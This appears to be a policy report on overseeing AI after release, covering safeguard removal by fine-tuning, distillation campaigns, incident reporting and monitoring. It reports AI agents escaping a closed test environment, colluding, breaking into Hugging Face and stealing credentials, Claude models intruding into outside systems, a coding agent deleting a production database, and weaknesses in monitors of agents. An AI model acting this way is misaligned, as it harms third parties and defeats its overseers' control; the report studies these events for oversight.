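Other people can change the weights by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on their own examples. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident.

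The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of recent open models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely got in the testers' way. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got around the refusals.

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological hazards from a model's training data. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), this made the model more than ten times as resistant to later training in the subject as methods applied after the main training did. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. By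 contrast, the best methods for making a trained model "unlearn" something held up for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective. They conclude that it works better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as toxicity. It's unclear whether filtering can separate attack from defense in computer security, because both draw on much of the same knowledge. Somebody with enough time and money may still be able to retrain a model that resists retraining ten times as long. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports more work on safeguards built into open models but describes them as "early-stage and technically demanding."

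### How distillation works

A developer can keep its weights private and still lose control of what the model can do. In distillation, somebody trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher":

1. **Collect tasks.** The person making the copy gathers a large set of questions, such as programming problems.
2. **Ask the teacher.** They send the tasks to the stronger model and save its answers, along with its reasoning if they can get it.
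3. **Clean the answers.** They discard mistakes and duplicates, often with the help of another model.
4. **Train the student.** The student predicts each saved answer one fragment at a time, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's actual next fragment more likely.
5. **Test and repeat.** They test the student on new tasks and collect more answers where it is weak.

The fourth step commonly minimizes a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the student gave to the teacher's next fragment. Raising that probability from 10% to 50% reduces the penalty from about 2.3 to about 0.7. Over millions of answers, the student learns problem-solving methods that also work on tasks it wasn't trained on.

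AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about competitors doing it without permission.

A distilled model doesn't inherit the original model's monitoring, because the usage logs, classifiers and account checks stay on the original developer's servers. It may learn some refusals, but only if the answers it is trained on include them, and a collection of programming problems would include few. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the training exchanges barely touch those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. This is plausible, but it comes from Anthropic's own research, and the company has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from distilling its models.

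### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Anthropic, 2026, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

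By September Anthropic had a much larger figure for Alibaba and had attributed new campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
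| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The daily averages are accurate only if each campaign ran throughout its period. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but it ranks higher by daily average, at more than three times Moonshot's rate. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day.

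The other two companies used intermediaries. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other services. MiniMax used a shell company to resell Claude and OpenAI's models, probably to harvest its customers' conversations, according to Anthropic.

Other organizations have made similar accusations. OpenAI and Google reported extraction attempts in February, according to Just Security. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese developers of extracting "billions of tokens" (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies called distillation "the core" of the developers' strategy. Distillation's role in that strategy is harder to establish than the existence of the campaigns. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*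 (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

Chen and Zhang (2026) covered Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, told the newspaper that the accusation was a "kick away the ladder" tactic to hold back China's AI and that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that it's common, but that doesn't answer its complaint, which is about fake accounts, stolen payment details and copying against its terms.

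### How developers detect distillation

A single request in a distillation campaign can look like ordinary work. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The campaign becomes visible when variations of that prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Shared payment methods and synchronized timing can link the accounts, and internet addresses and other technical details can point to the company behind them. Anthropic matched such details from Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of the company's senior staff.

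Detection therefore depends on the logs and counts that only a hosted model provides, and it gives the developer a chance to act. Anthropic blocks suspicious requests, bans accounts and can ask users to verify their identity. It also has Claude summarize its reasoning, because a summary is less useful than the full text for training another model. These measures appear to have some effect. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. But a developer that protects its newest model can still lose similar abilities through an older one or a competitor's.

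Account bans are a weak remedy for copying. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to other accounts. A ban also can't retrieve answers that someone has already saved. And when a company buys old transcripts from a reseller, the developer sees only the original customers' requests, which may have been normal.

Stealing the weights would be worse for the developer, because a thief gets the model itself rather than an imitation. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A hacker or dishonest employee could then run the model without the developer's monitoring and remove its trained refusals, as with any open-weight model. Developers can limit access to the files and watch for unusually large transfers, but if they miss the theft, they won't know the copy exists. An openly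 released model at least has a known release date, and outsiders can test it.

### How long a capability stays on monitored servers

Even without theft, open-weight models eventually catch up with earlier hosted models. The time this takes limits how long central monitoring can cover a new capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model on a combined index.

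When the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, 2026, the model matched a closed one released 64 days earlier. It was still the best open model on December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days, and the gap will keep growing until a better open model appears.

Other estimates use different tests. The research group Epoch AI lists several of its own in *Open-weight models*, and Barry describes the group's estimate for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

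| Source | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days, or 177 for the best US open model |

The two hacking estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened between July and October. AISI's own comparison suggests that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. But AISI warned that its results couldn't predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly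 below the most recent frontier models.

Suppose a hosted model gains a dangerous ability on January 1. If open models are three months behind, the ability will be available by April without central monitoring, and if they are seven months behind, by August. The developer can still monitor its own users after that, but anyone who wants to avoid monitoring can use an open model. The January break-in by Claude was in Anthropic's logs for about seven months before anyone noticed it. If a harm takes that long to find, an open model may already be able to cause it by then.

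The months of lead time still help if people use them to fix whatever the model could attack. AISI calls this "preparation time" for defenders with access to the best closed models, though they may need to work quickly. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

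Developers can gain more time by withholding a model from the public. Anthropic saw distillation attempts against Fable but none against Mythos 5, which isn't available to the general public. The estimates of the gap also start from public release, and companies may have had the same abilities in private for months before. But distillation may be one reason the gap is so short. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and Z.ai, which release leading open models, of distilling Claude. Nobody has shown how much longer the gap would be without distillation.

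### What open weights offer in return

Some safety research requires access to the weights. For example, studying how a model represents a lie may require examining its internal activity, which a hosted service usually doesn't reveal. Tse and colleagues also point out that outsiders can check a developer's statements about an open model without asking permission. AISI uses open weights in some of its work for the same reason.

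Users gain privacy and independence. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to choose between a 30-day retention rule and an older model, because no patient data leaves the building. A company or government also can't take the model away overnight, as happened to customers of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Open models can serve people whom large companies overlook. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal. A remote off switch would be of little use for such a model, and its users hardly need one.

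Privacy depends on who runs the model. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Some customers exposed internal company code and working passwords this way. They would have avoided this by running Kimi's published weights on their own machines.

Most people and businesses don't have the hardware to run the largest open models, so many pay a hosting company to do it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Hosts like Fireworks can keep logs, run classifiers and install patches, so some use of a model can still be monitored after its weights are released.

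Each host of an open model sees only its own customers, and an attacker can look for a host that keeps no logs. To be certain that nobody is watching, the attacker has to control the machines, which is expensive for the largest models. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of frontier open models to come mostly from well-resourced groups. This is only partly reassuring, because those groups can do the most damage.

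### The marginal-risk argument

Defenders of open release often argue that we should judge a model by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. A model that explains something people can already find in a library book adds little risk, even if the subject is dangerous.

The marginal risk of releasing an open model depends on what was already available. Suppose 100 people want to use AI for the same crime. Safeguards on hosted models stop 90 of them, and the other 10 succeed. Then a developer releases an equally capable open model, and 50 succeed, while the rest lack the skill or hardware to use it. The marginal risk of the release is 40 crimes. If a second company releases an equally capable open model a month later, its marginal risk is close to zero.

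The argument is therefore strong for models that match existing open ones and much weaker for the first open model to reach a new level of capability. It also fails if it compares an open model with hosted models but ignores their monitoring. The hosted model in the example could do everything the open one could, but it led to a fifth as many crimes.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a related case against restricting open weights. Researchers have removed safeguards from closed models as well as open ones, because many companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service. Restricting open weights would leave that weakness in place. This is a good reason to secure fine-tuning services, but a company that sells fine-tuning still has controls it would lose by releasing the weights. It can screen the customer's training data, log what the altered model does and switch it off.

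Small increases can also add up across releases. If each of ten releases raises the number of successful crimes by 5% over the one before, together they raise it by 63%. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, rather than only with its predecessor, would reveal the total increase.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A hosting company can block such requests and report the user, but no company sees what people generate with models on their own computers.

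Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to defend itself against the break-in by OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different targets, since a technology company can start using a new model within hours, while a hospital with old equipment may take years to benefit.

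The marginal risk of an open model is hard to measure after release because nobody has the usage logs or knows how much the model is used in total. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from before release, including tests of what the model can do after someone retrains it to cause harm. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, accept that open models need more conservative safety thresholds than hosted ones for this reason.

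Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged release, in which a developer offers limited access first and publishes the weights later. During the first stage, the developer still has its logs and can patch or withdraw the model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Eleven days would have been enough to notice a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI noticed in about three days. Detecting a harm like the bromide poisoning, which built up over three months, would have required a much longer first stage.

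## Company-held usage data and public adverse-event databases

AI developers usually decide who else can see their usage logs. Drug makers similarly receive most reports about their medicines first, but the law requires them to pass those reports on to the FDA, and anyone can search the FDA's public records of them.

### What drug makers have to report

According to De, a company must alert the FDA within 15 days of learning that even one patient, in any country, had a serious and unexpected reaction. "Serious" includes reactions that lead to death or hospitalization, and "unexpected" means that the drug's label doesn't list the reaction. Companies send other US reports in periodic batches. A report of ordinary itching after stopping cetirizine would not have triggered the 15-day rule, so it could have waited months for the next batch.

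This duty matters because, as of 2018, 95% of the reports in the FDA's drug database had come through manufacturers.

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single public site meant to replace seven databases. The old databases took in about six million reports a year on products including drugs, vaccines, cosmetics, and animal food. They cost about $37 million a year to run, or roughly $6 per report, not counting the time companies and doctors spend writing them. With AEMS, the FDA publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

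Real-time publication will help researchers, but it removes only a short delay at the end of the process. In the cetirizine case, which took fifteen years, it would have made each report public up to three months sooner.

The public records also include duplicates and leave out the written account of what happened to the patient, which a researcher has to request separately. But an outsider can choose a drug and a reaction, count the reports and challenge the FDA's interpretation of them.

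### What outsiders can see of AI use

Nobody outside OpenAI can analyze ChatGPT's logs, so researchers can't redo the analysis with a different definition if they doubt the company's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, or its count of police referrals.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for safeguards, and 15% for downstream impact, which includes how people use the models and was the lowest-scoring area. Companies have published more studies of use since then, but they still choose which questions the studies address.

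Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on the news. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the crowdsourced AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The FDA receives that many reports in less than two hours. The comparison is a little unfair, because one AI incident can affect thousands of people while a drug report usually concerns one. But bad advice that makes one person ill rarely becomes news. Reporting to the database is also slow, with an average delay of 170 days for incidents involving self-driving cars.

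### Incident-reporting laws

Three laws now require, or will soon require, developers to report some incidents to a government:

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm; injury or death from loss of control of a model or from theft of its weights; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 1, 2026 |
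| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same list as California's | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | August 2, 2025 |

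The EU law has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Stein and colleagues point to Article 72, on monitoring after release, and Article 73, on serious incidents. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of the high-risk rules.

The American thresholds for reporting AI incidents are far higher than the one for medicines. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The man who ate bromide spent three weeks in the hospital. If a drug had unexpectedly put him there, its manufacturer would have had 15 days to report the case. SB 53 would not require a report of one person's illness after bad advice, because it is neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control.

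The EU's definition is closer to the one for drugs. It covers serious harm to one person's health, even if the AI system led to it only indirectly, so a similar poisoning in Europe might qualify. But the provider would have to find out about the poisoning first.

SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report its models' intrusions into outside systems either, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic found that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. The case for required reporting is stronger for the break-in at Hugging Face, since OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed environment. A regulator would still have to decide whether the models had used deception and whether the escape showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

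The reports are mostly not public. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from public-records requests. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymized summary each year. Members of the public can also report critical incidents to the office, but they can't search the reports companies have sent.

None of the three laws requires developers to publish regular totals of how much people use their models. SB 53 does make developers describe a new model's intended uses. Under the EU AI Act, the number of registered users can help determine whether a model poses systemic risk, and the Commission can ask developers for information.

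The closest requirement to report usage is in another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms and search engines publish their average monthly users in the EU every six months. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. A regulator could not use this figure to turn incident reports into a rate, because it covers only one feature in the EU and counts people rather than messages.

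### What METR has been able to see

The nonprofit METR has seen more of AI companies' records than most outsiders. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. According to METR's *Updates*, it also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, spending three weeks on each, and found new weaknesses in both.

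After the Claude intrusions, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate them. METR could read transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees could share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything because some information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it wanted evaluators to see that material and publish their conclusions.

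In a study published in November, METR used such access to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks, and that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of its models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

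The access also showed how much a public summary can leave out. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes the private version as less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure considered plausible, even one above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public sentence may have been accurate, but it gave readers little idea how close the number was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

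But the public can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers, a fair concern in a study of how to do AI research faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what that evidence means.

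The terms have differed between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms, which limited them to Anthropic's internal report and allowed the company to veto publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the METR team changed none of its conclusions.

### Findings on the incidents

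METR doesn't seem to have published its findings on the Claude intrusions yet. On December 5, 2026, METR's home page featured an investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident but nothing on Anthropic's.

In the OpenAI investigation, METR could examine activity only from July 7 to 13 and had to answer seven set questions, none of which covered why the behavior had arisen. It could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, then twice invited them back when the data proved too limited. They found that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to avoid detection by people.

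There were too many transcripts for people to read, so METR relied on AI to go through them. It mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the break-in. In one case, the AI reader's account did not make clear that an agent's action had been plainly malicious and deceptive. METR found no sign that the AI reader had done this on purpose, but a later investigation could reduce the risk by also using another company's model.

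METR had asked for much more in July. According to The Decoder, it wanted independent investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. They could then examine whether particular training runs had caused the behavior and whether the developer's planned fix would work. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested releasing basic facts sooner.

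### The conflict of interest

A company that searches its own logs pays for the search and may then face lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation over what it finds. It also decides what counts as an incident, what period to search and which results to publish. It can therefore look better than it is, without lying, by searching less.

Suppose two developers each have 20 serious incidents a year. One searches thoroughly and reports 15, while the other barely looks and reports two. The careful developer appears more than seven times as dangerous. Stein and colleagues raise a similar concern that companies may have a reason to detect less misuse if they have to publish how many accounts they close for it.

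Drug makers have the same conflict, despite their legal duty to report. In 2012 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that Roche had not properly assessed about 80,000 reports from a support programme for American patients, including 15,161 reports of deaths. Nobody knew whether the medicines had caused any of the deaths. British inspectors found the backlog during a routine inspection. No American regulator routinely inspects AI usage logs.

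Independent evaluators also have a conflict of interest, though a weaker one, because they may need the company's permission to do another evaluation. METR doesn't seem to depend on AI companies for money, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But funding doesn't guarantee access, and a company that disliked one report could give evaluators less access for the next one.

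AI companies can reply that they have disclosed incidents nobody else had noticed, as Anthropic did with the Claude intrusions. Anthropic later published the full transcript of the most worrying case and withdrew its own milder account. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes publish damaging information when the law probably doesn't require it.

It is much weaker evidence of how many incidents stay hidden, since no count includes them. Anthropic also found the fourth intrusion only because staff were gathering transcripts for METR, so an outside investigation can improve a company's own search before the investigators have read anything.

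Other incidents were first discovered outside the company whose model caused them. At least a week passed before OpenAI realized that its own models had carried out the attack, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic notes that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, unlike in Anthropic's own tests.

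### Proposals for sharing more

Researchers have proposed several ways to give outsiders more data. The approach in the last row of this table adapts the FDA's Sentinel System, in which health organizations keep their records and run the FDA's searches on them.

| Proposal | What it would reveal | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Government requests for data (Stein and colleagues) | Users, volume of use, industries, account closures and incidents | Government analysts, and some loss of commercial secrecy |
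| Public reports by hosting companies, plus a system for reporting harms (Bommasani and colleagues) | How widely people use each model, including open ones, and what harms they report | Little new data for hosts to collect, but staff to assess reports |
| Expert panels (Abraham and colleagues) | Whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or under control | Experts' time |
| Sentinel-style queries | How often models give a particular kind of answer or take a particular action | A common data format, computing power and audits |

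Stein and colleagues would have governments start with basic requests, such as the size of a model's user base and the amount of text it processes. Governments could also ask for usage broken down by industry, which might show, for example, that many employers screen job applicants with the same few systems. If those systems share a bias, they could repeatedly disadvantage the same applicants. These breakdowns are commercially sensitive because they show competitors where demand is.

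A government could ask companies to share usage data or require them to. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives combined data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. Voluntary requests are quicker to set up, but the companies with the most to hide can decline. Stein and colleagues also suggest collecting anonymized chats from users who consent. This would give researchers actual text, but those users may use AI differently from people who refuse.

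The California report assigns more of the work to hosts, the companies that run models for others or offer them for download. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that hosts publish periodic counts of queries, users or downloads. These counts would cover open-weight models whose developers can't see who uses them, but would miss private copies. Hosts already have most of these numbers, so publishing them should take little extra work.

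Usage counts alone would not reveal harm, so the report also recommends a system for reporting adverse events. Existing regulators could act on some of what that system revealed without new AI laws. The report also calls for legal protection for outside researchers who test models, because companies' terms of service can expose these researchers to bans or lawsuits. A few months later, SB 53 included incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but no public usage counts.

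Abraham and colleagues ask what governments can do with the poor data they have now. Their method adjusts the number of known incidents for late reporting, growth in use and bursts of media attention. A panel of experts then decides which of six phases a type of harm is in. The phases range from no known cases, through rare cases and rapid growth, to a persistent or rare problem that safeguards are containing.

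Self-driving cars were a good test for the method because California's Department of Motor Vehicles collects both collision reports and the miles companies drive in testing. Deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video of real people, were much harder because nobody counts how often people make them. The researchers instead used "stars," a kind of bookmark, on eight popular software projects and halved the weight of each star every two years. Stars are an imprecise measure of use, since people can star a project without ever using it, or use it for fraud without starring it.

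The researchers concluded that statistical models were inadequate on their own and that experts had to make the final judgment. A panel of such experts could help a legislature decide whether deepfake fraud needs a new law, but it could not tell OpenAI whether its latest model gives worse medical advice than the previous one.

A Sentinel-style system could come closer to answering that. Suppose a regulator learned of the bromide case and wanted to know how common the fault was:

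1. It would write a definition, such as an answer that offers bromide as a substitute for table salt without warning that it is toxic.
2. It would send the same search program to every large developer and host.
3. Each company would run the program on its own logs, or on a random sample of them.
4. The company would return a table of matching answers, total answers and accounts for each model version, leaving out groups small enough to identify someone.

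The computing needed to search a sample of a million conversations would cost about $490 at the rate Anthropic reported for Clio, $49 per 100,000 conversations. If the fault occurred in one conversation out of 10,000, the sample would contain about 100 examples, give or take 20. The larger expenses would be agreeing on a common format, checking the search program for mistakes in each company's data and employing people who could interpret the results.

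The regulator would also have to check that companies searched everything they were supposed to. Its staff could hold 100 test conversations through ordinary accounts and see whether the search found them. If a company had left out a random 5% of its logs, the search would have a more than 99% chance of missing at least one test conversation. This test would not catch a company that had left out only its business customers' logs, so auditors would also need to inspect the underlying systems.

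The system would still not cover private copies of open models or conversations under zero data retention. Where customers hold their own logs, the regulator would also have to send its search to them. It would still need hospital data to learn how many people had been poisoned.

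## Harms that are complete before a correction arrives

Logs, audits and fast patches can help prevent a fault from causing further harm, but they can't undo harm that is already complete. A correction can come too late when the harm takes only seconds, continues without the model, or happens during testing, before there is any release to monitor.

PocketOS, a small software company, lost its main database and all its backups in nine seconds on April 24, 2026. An AI coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted them with a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Nobody can understand an alert and step in that fast, and PocketOS would still have been offline even if Anthropic had patched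 Claude a minute later.

Switching off a model also does nothing about a harm that no longer depends on it. A stolen password is a mild case, because its owner can change it. A leaked medical record can't be made private again, since nobody can find and delete every copy. Death is permanent, and a pathogen made with a model's help can keep spreading after the model is switched off.

Tests can cause harm too. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested in the Pacific in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. AI developers who test how well a model can hack may likewise underestimate what they have to contain. In Anthropic's tests, a malicious package from one Claude model ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and another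 Claude model scanned roughly 9,000 internet targets.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case of this kind began in OpenAI's hacking tests. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. With its usual safeguards off, OpenAI relied on a closed environment to keep the models away from the internet. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give the sequence:

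| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Agents caused suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network | An OpenAI security tool; staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Agents crashed an internal service that they had taken over | OpenAI's monitoring; staff took the service offline and repaired it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | |
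| July 8 | Agents reached the internet | Nobody at OpenAI until after July 19 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, using AI to sort its security alerts |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI system had attacked it | |
| July 19 | Agents took control of a group of OpenAI's research machines | An OpenAI security tool |
| July 20 | OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company | The two companies, by comparing evidence |

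In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That fits the July 19 alert, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack on its own systems. OpenAI had even contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer worried about its own data.

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild machines and replace the stolen credentials. Those steps could block further access, but they couldn't make the copied data private again.

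In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the attack's outside investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack.

OpenAI paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry with 16 questions for Sam Altman, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the attack as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found from its models.

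Monitoring after release could not have prevented this, because OpenAI never released the main model, but monitoring during the tests might have. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI says the system it was using by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It had studied the attack by late August, though, so the July version might have done worse.

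Staff also have to respond to an alert by stopping the run. On June 27, they received an alert, correctly traced its source and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That deadline would be fast enough for an attack that builds over days, but not for the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

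The shutdown was also slow. OpenAI stopped the hacking tests soon after the July 19 alert, but did not report that it had shut down all work with that family of research models until July 23. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version.

### Wentworth's argument about trial and error

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot," and it can learn from the attack because the damage was limited. Some AI safety researchers worry about failures that leave nobody in a position to learn. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues in four steps:

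1. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it until it works.
2. If this process works for AI, people will probably fix the dangerous problems and survive.
3. So if AI kills everyone, the process will probably have failed in some way.
4. People who want to prevent extinction should therefore concentrate on the cases where it fails.

Wentworth's conclusion is about where to direct effort, and someone can accept it and still expect trial and error to succeed. Suppose trial and error has a 90% chance of working, with a 1% risk of extinction if it works and a 50% risk if it doesn't. The total risk is then 5.9%, and about 85% of it comes from the unlikely case where trial and error fails.

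The second step assumes that people who see a problem will fix it. OpenAI's experience counts against that assumption, since a team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. Trial and error can therefore fail even when the evidence is visible, which makes it less reliable than Wentworth's argument requires.

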